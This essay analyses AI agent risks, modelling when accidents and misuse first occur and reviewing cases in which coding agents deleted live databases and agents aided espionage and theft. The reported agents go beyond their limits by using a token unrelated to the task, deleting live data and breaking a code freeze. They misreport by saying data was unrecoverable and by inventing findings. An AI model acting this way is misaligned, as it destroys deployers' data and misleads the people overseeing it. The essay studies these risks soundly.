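# Which AI agent risks a few permissive deployers can cause, and which need broad adoption

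## Two kinds of agent risk: those a few deployers can cause and those that need broad adoption

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a payment account. A chatbot can draft an email. An agent can send it, read the reply and move money on the strength of it, often with little human oversight, as Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?*

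The harms attributed to AI agents range from a deleted database to people losing their say over the state. Some need only one careless firm. For example, a firm can lose a database to an agent even if no other firm uses agents. Others need broad adoption, such as an economy becoming unable to function without agents, which would take many firms and a great deal of work. Estimating when a given harm will arrive therefore requires knowing whether it depends on the behaviour of the most reckless users or on the spread of agents through ordinary business.

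### Agents, deployers and six risks

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". It ranks systems by how much control the user gives up, from programs whose steps don't depend on the model's output to agents that write and run their own code. An agent's tools matter most for the study of harm. Stein points out that an agent with only analysis tools can mislead its user but cannot itself delete a file or send a payment. Stein tracked 177,436 publicly listed agent tools and, using downloads as a proxy for use, found that tools for acting on outside systems (editing files, sending emails, trading) rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

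A deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and decides what it can access. This can be the company that developed the model. When a firm runs an agent that a vendor hosts, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the firm and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, which is a sensible rule for counting. A permissive deployer gives agents wider access with less review than most other deployers do, so some deployers will always be permissive, however careful the average becomes. Aggregate adoption is the share of an economy's work that people and organisations do through AI agents.

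How permissive a deployment is depends largely on its settings. Stein observes that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, and gives the example of Claude Code, a coding agent that asks for permission by default but has a mode that doesn't. Wide access would count as a risk factor as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term, meaning a property that makes failure more likely but isn't itself a failure. A deployment can have several risk factors and still run well. Some evidence suggests that such choices matter more than the choice of model. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small and medium-sized firms, found in its data that the model mattered far less than a configuration decision the firm had probably not made consciously. The firm that buys an agent may describe its job in one sentence, whereas a vendor's safety evaluation specifies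 the task precisely.

Most agent risks fall into six types. In an accident, an agent does damage that nobody wanted, such as wiping a company's records. In a misuse campaign, people direct agents at espionage, theft or fraud. An uncontrolled agent acts outside the limits its operator set, and the operator either doesn't know or can't stop it promptly. In a correlated failure, many agents go wrong together because they share a model, training data or inputs. Economic dependence means that nobody can return the agents' work to people, or move it to another provider, in the time available. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without a sudden takeover.

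Accidents, misuse and uncontrolled agents usually count as few-deployer risks, meaning that one or a few permissive deployers are enough to cause the first occurrence. Correlated failure, economic dependence and gradual disempowerment usually count as broad-adoption risks, which become serious only when agents do a large share of all work or of critical work. Simple arithmetic shows where this classification holds and where it can fail.

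### First occurrence, frequency and total damage

People who ask when a risk will arrive may mean the date of the first event, the number of events per year after that, or the total damage from all events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds four senses of "risk" in use: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and the expected loss, which is probability times consequence. In Kasirzadeh's example of expected loss, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and each error has an average liability cost of $500,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. Estimating total damage requires both probabilities and consequences, while estimating the date of the first event requires only probabilities.

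The number of incidents, the risk per use and the severity of harm can also move in different directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, builds one index of incidents involving leading AI systems and another of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. Over two years, that means about four times as many incidents but about twenty times as much use, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and the incident index combines very different kinds of harm.

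The worst single losses seem to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit alleging that Google's AI search had cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Insurers fear that a few enormous losses will come to outweigh all the small ones. If they do, the date of the first event and the number of later ones will be poor predictors of the total loss.

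### When the first event comes

Let deployer i have a hazard rate h_i, the expected number of harmful events it causes per year. If the rate is steady, the deployer gets through a time t without an event with probability exp(−h_i × t). If deployers are also independent of one another, the chance that every one of them gets through is the product of these terms, and the exponents add up:

chance of no event by time t = exp(−t × sum of all h_i)

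The mean wait for the first event is one divided by the sum of all deployers' event rates. A thousand deployers who each average one event per hundred years add as much to that sum as ten million who each average one per million years.

The top row of the table gives the result for an invented population of a million deployers. Of these, 999,000 are careful, with a hazard rate of one in a million per year, and 1,000 are permissive, with a rate of one in a hundred. The other rows change one thing at a time.

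| Population | Events a year, careful deployers | Events a year, permissive deployers | Mean wait for the first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999,000 careful, 1,000 permissive | 1 | 10 | 33 days |
| Twice as many careful deployers | 2 | 10 | 30 days |
| Half as many permissive deployers | 1 | 5 | 61 days |
| No permissive deployers | 1 | 0 | 1 year |
| Careful deployers at one in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 18 days |

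The two groups together cause about 11 events a year. The permissive deployers are 0.1% of the population but have a 91% chance of causing the first event. Adding another 999,000 careful firms would bring that event forward by about three days, while halving the number of permissive deployers would delay it by four weeks. With numbers like these, a survey of how many firms use agents is a poor way to predict when the first accident will happen.

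The permissive group determines when the first accident happens only while its number times its hazard rate exceeds the same product for the careful group. With 999 careful deployers to every permissive one, the permissive deployers have to be about a thousand times as hazardous for the two groups to contribute equally. In the top row they are ten thousand times as hazardous. In the last row, the careful deployers' rate rises to one in 100,000, which is still very low, and both groups contribute about ten events a year. Doubling the careful group then cuts the mean wait for the first accident from 18 days to 12, so ordinary adoption has a substantial effect on the timing.

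*Intent Drift at SME Scale* supports the idea that deployers differ, and Trout and colleagues argue that two customer-facing agents doing the same job can carry very different risks if only one has output filters and proper human oversight. Neither source provides a measurement showing a thousandfold difference. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing firms do not bear the full social cost of unverified agents, so they invest in checking only as far as liability, insurance or reputation makes it profitable. That would keep permissive deployers in business and also make the supposedly careful ones less careful than they should be.

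Size complicates the count further. A deployer's hazard rate is its number of incidents per task multiplied by its rate of tasks, so a cautious bank with a very large fleet of agents may have a higher rate than a reckless start-up with three. Trout and colleagues want insurance premiums to follow usage largely for this reason. Size may also affect how much damage each event does. Suppose that in the top row an event at a careful deployer, typically a larger organisation, does a hundred times as much damage as one at a permissive deployer. The careful group then causes 9% of the events and 91% of the damage, though the permissive group still determines when the first event happens.

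The result also depends on the model's two assumptions. Hazard rates are unlikely to stay constant, and for rarer harms this makes a large difference. If all deployers together cause an average of one event every ten years, the chance of a first event reaches one half after 6.9 years. If the combined rate starts at that level but doubles every year, as the incident index of Trout and colleagues did, the chance reaches one half after about two and a half years.

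The number of deployers able to cause a particular harm also changes. The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, when only a few deployers have it. The buffer ends at the latest when an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, gains the capability. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the buffer may be short. Weaker models can close some of the gap by using more computing power at the time of use, and once somebody has worked out a good scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and memory), its design spreads freely.

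The other assumption is that deployers fail independently, which does not hold when they share a model. If all 1,000 permissive deployers run agents with the same hidden flaw and fail together once a century on average, each still has a hazard rate of one in a hundred a year, and the group still averages ten failures a year. But the mean wait for the group's first failure is 100 years instead of 37 days, and all 1,000 deployers then fail at once.

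### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes a similar calculation for a group in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everybody, and each acts only if doing so looks good for all. One of its historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

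In the model, the step has a true value V, and each member perceives V plus a random error with cumulative distribution F. If V is negative, a member mistakes it for positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N members makes this mistake and acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and V is −1, p is about 16%. The chance that someone acts is then about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the most optimistic of many estimates tends to be too high.

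The formula becomes the first-event model if p is replaced by a deployer's chance of causing an event within time t, 1 − exp(−h_i × t), and allowed to differ between deployers. The fit with AI agents is looser in other respects. The curse concerns a deliberate step, whereas an accident is the unintended result of a decision to grant the access that makes it possible. Firms deploying agents also mostly aim at profit, so self-interest plays a part as well as honest error.

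The curse also weakens when people know about it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a group member's own estimate of an action's value should be before they act, assuming that everyone in the group reasons the same way and the true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four, compared with zero for someone who ignores the problem. A reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects every kind of agent. The objection is fair but only slightly reassuring about deployers, who would need to know roughly how many others face the same choice and hold back because of it.

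Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations make themselves less likely to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes this remedy and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that history does not clearly support it. Some unilateral acts turn out well. The objection does not change the formula, under which an act that really is harmful becomes more likely as more people are able to commit it.

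A single actor can also prevent an outcome that requires everyone to take part, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. For example, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution with its veto. In the same way, one deployer can defeat a safety rule that works only if every deployer follows it.

### Harms that depend on a share of all work

Aggregate adoption, by contrast, is the average fraction of work that deployers hand to agents, weighted by each deployer's share of the economy's work. The weights sum to one, so no deployer can add more than its own share. If all million deployers in the invented population above are equally large, and the 1,000 permissive ones hand all their work to agents, aggregate adoption rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even though the same 1,000 deployers brought the first accident forward from a year to a month.

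For a harm such as economic dependence, the typical firm's behaviour matters far more than the most extreme firm's. An economy may be able to cope with the withdrawal of its agents only while enough people still do the work and know how to do it. How many people are enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between industries.

Adoption is "broad" when agents do a large share of the work, however few firms use them. If one company clears most of a country's payments, its decision to use agents for that job could hand them a large share of a critical function. Suppliers can also be concentrated. Trout and colleagues cite market data in which three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault at one of them could affect thousands of firms that made their choices separately.

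The two kinds of risk also affect each other's timing. Trout and colleagues suggest that a bad enough accident could set AI adoption back by a decade, much as Three Mile Island and Fukushima did to nuclear power. An early event caused by a few deployers might then postpone the harms that need broad adoption, which is one reason to be wary of putting all six risks on a single timeline that tracks rising capability.

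### How existing taxonomies draw the line

Most classifications group AI risks by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. Stein divides the risks of agents into misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an agent pursuing something other than what its user intended), and structural risks, which may come from deploying agents in place of people on a large scale. Stein adds that misuse and mistakes have already done real damage, while structural risks are mostly theoretical so far. The first-event model would predict this order, but the order is hardly proof of the model, because slow harms are also harder to see.

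Goemans and colleagues come closest to naming broad adoption explicitly. They use "diffusion effects" to mean the aggregate effects of widespread deployment and of interactions among many AI systems, and they argue that nobody can predict these effects by testing one model. Their examples are monoculture, where one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw turns up everywhere, and cascading failures among agents in connected systems such as financial markets.

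The most useful test for sorting the six risks is to ask what would happen if a single actor behaved differently, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) do in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. With misuse or accidents, changing one malicious person's motives or making one engineer more cautious could greatly reduce the chance of harm. With structural risks, such a change would leave the risk much the same. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever set the snow moving.

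The test does not separate the two kinds of risk cleanly. If there are 1,000 permissive deployers, reforming any one of them barely changes the date of the first accident, because 999 remain. A single deployer causes each accident, but the expectation that one will happen soon does not depend on any particular firm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recognize that market pressure can contribute to an accident involving only one deployer. In the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, the system had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

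In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), too, a risk's cause does not determine how many deployers it takes. The paper treats misuse as a risk that a few deployers can cause, since a single motivated actor with AI might do what once took a team of experts. Its systemic category consists of effects that need no individual system to behave badly, but it includes the concentration of power, which is by definition the work of a few. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many risks fit no single category, and cite in support an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks.

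Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes two paths by which AI might lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually imagined as the act of a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

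The distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks concerns how harm unfolds over time. It doesn't match the split between few-deployer and broad-adoption risks, though the climate comparison suggests it does, because small disruptions can come from anyone. Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, includes both kinds. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, which requires adoption on a huge scale. Criminals also turn networks of hijacked household devices against power grids, which would take only a handful of deployers.

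## Agents that deleted data: the first accidents

Accidents are the easiest of the six risks to put a date on, because they have already happened. In most of the well-known accidents, an agent given a routine job deleted data that its deployer wanted to keep.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

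The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers, it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a "volume", a unit of storage at Railway. This required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deleting live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's programming interface deleted the database within nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

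Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway still had the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps offsite backups in case of disaster, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered everything.

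PocketOS, the deployer, had granted far more access than it knew. Crane had paid for the most expensive model and written safety rules into the project's configuration. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is weak evidence of what went on inside the model, but it shows that the rules were only instructions that the model could break. No person had to approve the command. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website but not one made through its programming interface, a gap it has since closed.

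Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much of this was PocketOS's choice. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Most of these types limit where a token works, not which operations it permits, so a narrower token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion.

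### Replit, 48,000 files and a television edit

Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit hosts the agent, so Lemkin and Replit count as joint deployers. The agent was under a code freeze, an order to change nothing in the live system, but it could still write to the live database while developing new code.

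No technical lock seems to have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. He also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand.

The deployer in the September 2026 case, described in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), was a single developer who used Anthropic's Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. These pointed to the live folders. While clearing the area, the agent followed the junctions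 and deleted about 55,550 files. The developer had wanted about 7,300 of them deleted, and the other 48,218 were live files.

The deletion took 103 seconds, or more than 500 files a second, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody watching could have stepped in, so a useful review had to happen before the command ran. The agent also destroyed the file contents that Git, a version-control system, had stored on the same computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup. The only source for the story is a Reddit post that is no longer online.

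The television case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) says the newspaper's unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. If that account is right, Mastiff was the deployer, and the missing safeguard was a separate copy of the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, denies that an agent deleted anything, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), and blames human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). TV4 has a reputation to protect, but a broadcaster speaking on the record is a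 better source than anonymous insiders, so the case shouldn't count as an agent accident without stronger evidence.

### Whether accidents stay with permissive deployers

In all three cases that count, the agent was working in a test or development area but damaged the live one. The same thing happened in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). Most of the deployers had tried to restrict the agent to a less important area rather than trust it with their live systems, but the restrictions were incomplete.

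That complicates the idea of a permissive deployer. PocketOS was very permissive in the access its agent actually had, but its intentions were fairly ordinary, and Crane maintains that the setup was what the vendors recommend. The hazard rate depends on actual access, not intentions, and a deployer may not know how much access its agent has until something goes wrong.

Blaming these deletions on permissive deployers also risks circular reasoning. An agent can delete a database only if it has enough access, so almost any deployer looks permissive after an accident. A proper test would classify deployers before counting their accidents, and none of the evidence on these deletions comes from such a test.

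Some other cases still fit the pattern of permissive deployers causing harm. Antipov draws a lesson from one about the harm that unlimited access rights can cause. In another 2026 case, Claude Code deleted a developer's live database and its snapshots, and Ferreira faults the developer for not limiting the agent's permissions.

Other accidents fit less well. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. An agent that can edit a folder of documents can usually delete them too, so the professor may have granted no more access than most users do. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer was working on preventing this kind of loss when it happened.

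Smaller accidents like these probably aren't limited to permissive deployers. When a product is normally used with wide access to the user's own files, ordinary deployers cause these accidents, and the number grows with adoption. Losing a company's live database still seems to require an unusual combination of access and missing safeguards, although the deployer may not have chosen it.

### Why incident counts don't settle the question

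Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, enough to show that the PocketOS incident was not isolated. But Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial interest in a long list.

Victims also decide which accidents become public. Crane and Lemkin posted on X, and the stock-options developer posted on Reddit. A founder with an audience and a grievance against a vendor has good reason to publish, but a bank might prefer to keep quiet about losing a test database. An agent's abject apology also helps a story spread. Claude appears often in these stories, but nobody has published the number of runs for each model, so this may reflect how many developers use it as much as how often it fails.

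The entries can also be wrong. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", though Lemkin got the data back. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operated Cursor, but Anthropic had supplied only the model. Anyone using such reports to count incidents by company would repeat the mistake.

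Surveys don't depend on who chooses to post about an accident, but they have other problems. In a survey by the software vendor Dataiku, more than half of UK firms said that an agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (reported in Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). The phrase could cover anything from a deleted database to a wrong price on a website, so the figure doesn't show how common data loss is. Dataiku also sells tools for managing AI, which gives it an interest in a high figure.

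Even a complete and accurate list would leave a larger problem. The number of published accidents depends on how many times people run agents, what share of those runs have permissive settings, how often each kind of run goes wrong and how many accidents become public:

published accidents = runs × (permissive share × permissive accident rate + careful share × careful accident rate) × fraction published

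The table uses invented numbers. One permissive run in 1,000 causes an accident, as does one careful run in 100,000.

| Change | Runs | Permissive share | Accidents | Fraction published | Published accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1% | 199 | 10% | 20 |
| Twice as much use | 20 million | 1% | 398 | 10% | 40 |
| More permissive use | 10 million | 3% | 397 | 10% | 40 |
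| More publicity | 10 million | 1% | 199 | 20% | 40 |

Published accidents double in each of the last three rows. In the second row, agents are as safe per run as before. In the third, a run is on average twice as dangerous because some users have loosened their settings. In the fourth, only people's willingness to report accidents has changed. Stricter default permissions would address the third case but not the fourth. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to publish the number of agent runs under each permission setting, along with the accidents. The companies that sell the agents are the most likely to have those figures.

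### Access granted in stages

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect few serious accidents. They argue that an AI system has to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and it would never get a more important job. They consider this requirement basic to how organizations adopt technology.

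Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the idea that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The deletions test their premise, because it is about organizations in general, but a deleted rental database is not a catastrophe and so doesn't refute their conclusion.

The premise describes what deployers intend fairly accurately. PocketOS had its agent working on staging, and the stock-options developer asked for changes to copies. But staged access protects a firm only if an agent with a minor job can reach only minor things, and here a forgotten token and 614 junctions gave the agents access to live data.

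A good record in lesser tasks can also be weaker evidence than it looks. The stock-options developer had seen ten jobs go well. If jobs are alike and independent, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes. The eleventh job was also unlike the first ten because it involved junctions.

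Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe the median outcome, so their argument is about typical firms. Suppose they are right about nearly all firms, and each of 10,000 firms has a one-in-1,000 chance of skipping the stages. If the firms act independently, the chance that none of them skips is about one in 22,000. The typical firm can therefore behave as Narayanan and Kapoor expect while one exception causes the first accident, as in the first-event model.

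Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better for what happens after an accident. They point out that self-driving car companies with weaker safety records tended to fail commercially. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind Waymo after losing its licence. The deletions had milder consequences. Replit and Railway both changed their products within days of bad publicity. Such corrections can keep an exception from becoming the norm, but they come too late to prevent the first accident.

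### Fewer firms plan to drop human approval

One survey suggests that firms became more cautious during 2026. The technology publication VentureBeat asks organizations whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Among respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents, the share already allowing this for some changes, or building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

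The 56% in the August survey comes from about 118 people, because 16% of the 140 respondents worked at organizations without such agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. VentureBeat instead drew on two separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, so the fall may partly reflect who answered. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on AI purchases, compared with 44% in the earlier survey. That difference can't explain the drop by itself, because the figure among those decision-makers also fell, from 88% to 61%.

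The headline number includes both firms that already allowed unreviewed changes and firms that planned to. In August, 32% of the agent-using group allowed them for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. The total could therefore have fallen a long way because firms shelved their plans, even if none withdrew a permission. Narayanan and Kapoor would also predict that firms limit their first unreviewed changes to low-risk ones.

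Plumb's data don't establish a cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, after the survey, so his call can't be the explanation. The timing better fits a run of disclosures that began in late July, when OpenAI reported that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several of them. However, there is no evidence that respondents had these disclosures in mind.

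The survey's main weakness for predicting accidents is that it measures only deliberate permission. Crane didn't know that the token could delete a database, and would presumably have answered that PocketOS kept a human in charge of live changes. Testing before release doesn't rule out accidents either. Among respondents whose organizations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one had passed and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Many of those failures were probably minor.

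### After the first accident

Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, and a less public accident probably happened before that. The remaining task is to estimate how many accidents will happen each year and how much they will cost.

Adoption figures are a poor guide to when the first accident will happen, but they help predict how many will follow. The number of accidents may not fall even when the accident rate does, because use can grow faster than the rate falls, as it did in Trout and colleagues' index.

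The damage from a deletion depends on what the agent can reach and whether a usable copy exists elsewhere. PocketOS lost only a weekend because Railway had a copy, while the stock-options developer had nothing to restore from. As firms give agents more valuable work, the average loss could grow even if deletions became rarer. Infrastructure companies can reduce losses with a single change. Railway now applies a 48-hour delay to deletions by any agent that uses its programming interface, including agents whose deployers don't know what their tokens can do.

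## Espionage and theft with AI agents: misuse by a few

The deployers in the deletion cases did not want to lose data, but in a misuse campaign the person directing the agent intends the harm, so asking that person to choose safer settings is pointless. The timing of such a campaign depends on when someone with a reason to attack gets a capable enough agent. It can also depend on what the victim has installed, as in the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

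### One group and about thirty targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used the agent against roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

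Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from studying a network to breaking into it. The percentage measures effort, which is a poor guide to importance. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the agent's findings and approving the attack, and the agent worked for one to four hours before and after that. The person's share was at most 14% of the total time, but the break-in could not go ahead without their approval.

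The details warrant caution because almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and recommends AI for cyber defence in the same report. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic also corrected its announcement a day after publishing it, changing the agent's activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction doesn't affect the number of targets, but Anthropic cites the speed and volume of requests as evidence of how much the AI did by itself.

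Anthropic's account is a little more credible because some of it is unflattering to its own product. Anthropic reports that Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, so the AI probably saved them less than 80–90% of the labour.

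If the account is broadly right, one willing group with access to a commercial agent was enough to run the campaign, and, as in the unilateralist's curse, everyone else's restraint did not prevent it. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case doesn't show that any willing group could have done the same. Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns, but that is a prediction. It is somewhat supported by the group's reliance on mostly freely available security software.

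More than one group is willing to misuse AI agents. Malpedia, a malware catalogue hosted by a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, lists 37 activity labels under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The number of labels is a rough sign of how many actors Anthropic tracks, but it doesn't indicate how many of them could run an espionage campaign. It may also leave out actors who use other companies' models.

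### The Binance theft

Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarises the exchange's account. In June an engineer on the team that develops the wallets that store Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview.

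On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they withdrew cryptocurrency over nearly four hours. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he points out that fake recruiters, malicious files and reused credentials are all familiar, and adds: "None of it required a model." Even if the attackers didn't need AI of their own, they may have used it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) mentions warnings from security experts that North Korean groups may be doing so.

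Neither Reuters nor Constantin reports what the AI tool did or how much access it had, so it is hard to tell whether the theft would have failed without it. The attackers had been targeting Binance since June and already controlled an engineer's computer. They might have reached the wallet developers another way, and the tool may only have saved them time.

Even so, the misuse in this case did not depend only on the attacker. It also depended on Binance, which had deployed the tool, presumably for ordinary business use. One attacker and one deployer are still enough for a first theft, so this remains a risk that a few deployers can create. But each company that gives an AI tool access to its internal systems may create another way in for attackers, and the attack surface grows with ordinary adoption.

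Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 100 serious attempts a year on large companies, and that 1% succeed against companies without an exploitable agent and 3% against companies with one. If 10% of the targets have such an agent, there are 1.2 successful attacks a year. At 50% there are 2, and at 90% there are 2.8, although the number of attackers and their skill haven't changed.

That calculation assumes attackers choose targets at random. If they can tell which companies have exploitable agents, they will attack those first, and the number of successes will approach three a year once there are enough exposed companies to occupy them. Further adoption would then add few thefts. For this kind of theft, the share of firms that use AI is less informative than the number of valuable targets whose agents have privileged access, which nobody seems to publish.

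### The adaptation buffer

Attackers who bring their own agent need a good enough model, and it is possible to estimate when they will get one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from two opposite cost trends. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A government worried about the most advanced models can watch a few enormous computing clusters, but one worried about a specific ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to watch more and more people as the cost falls.

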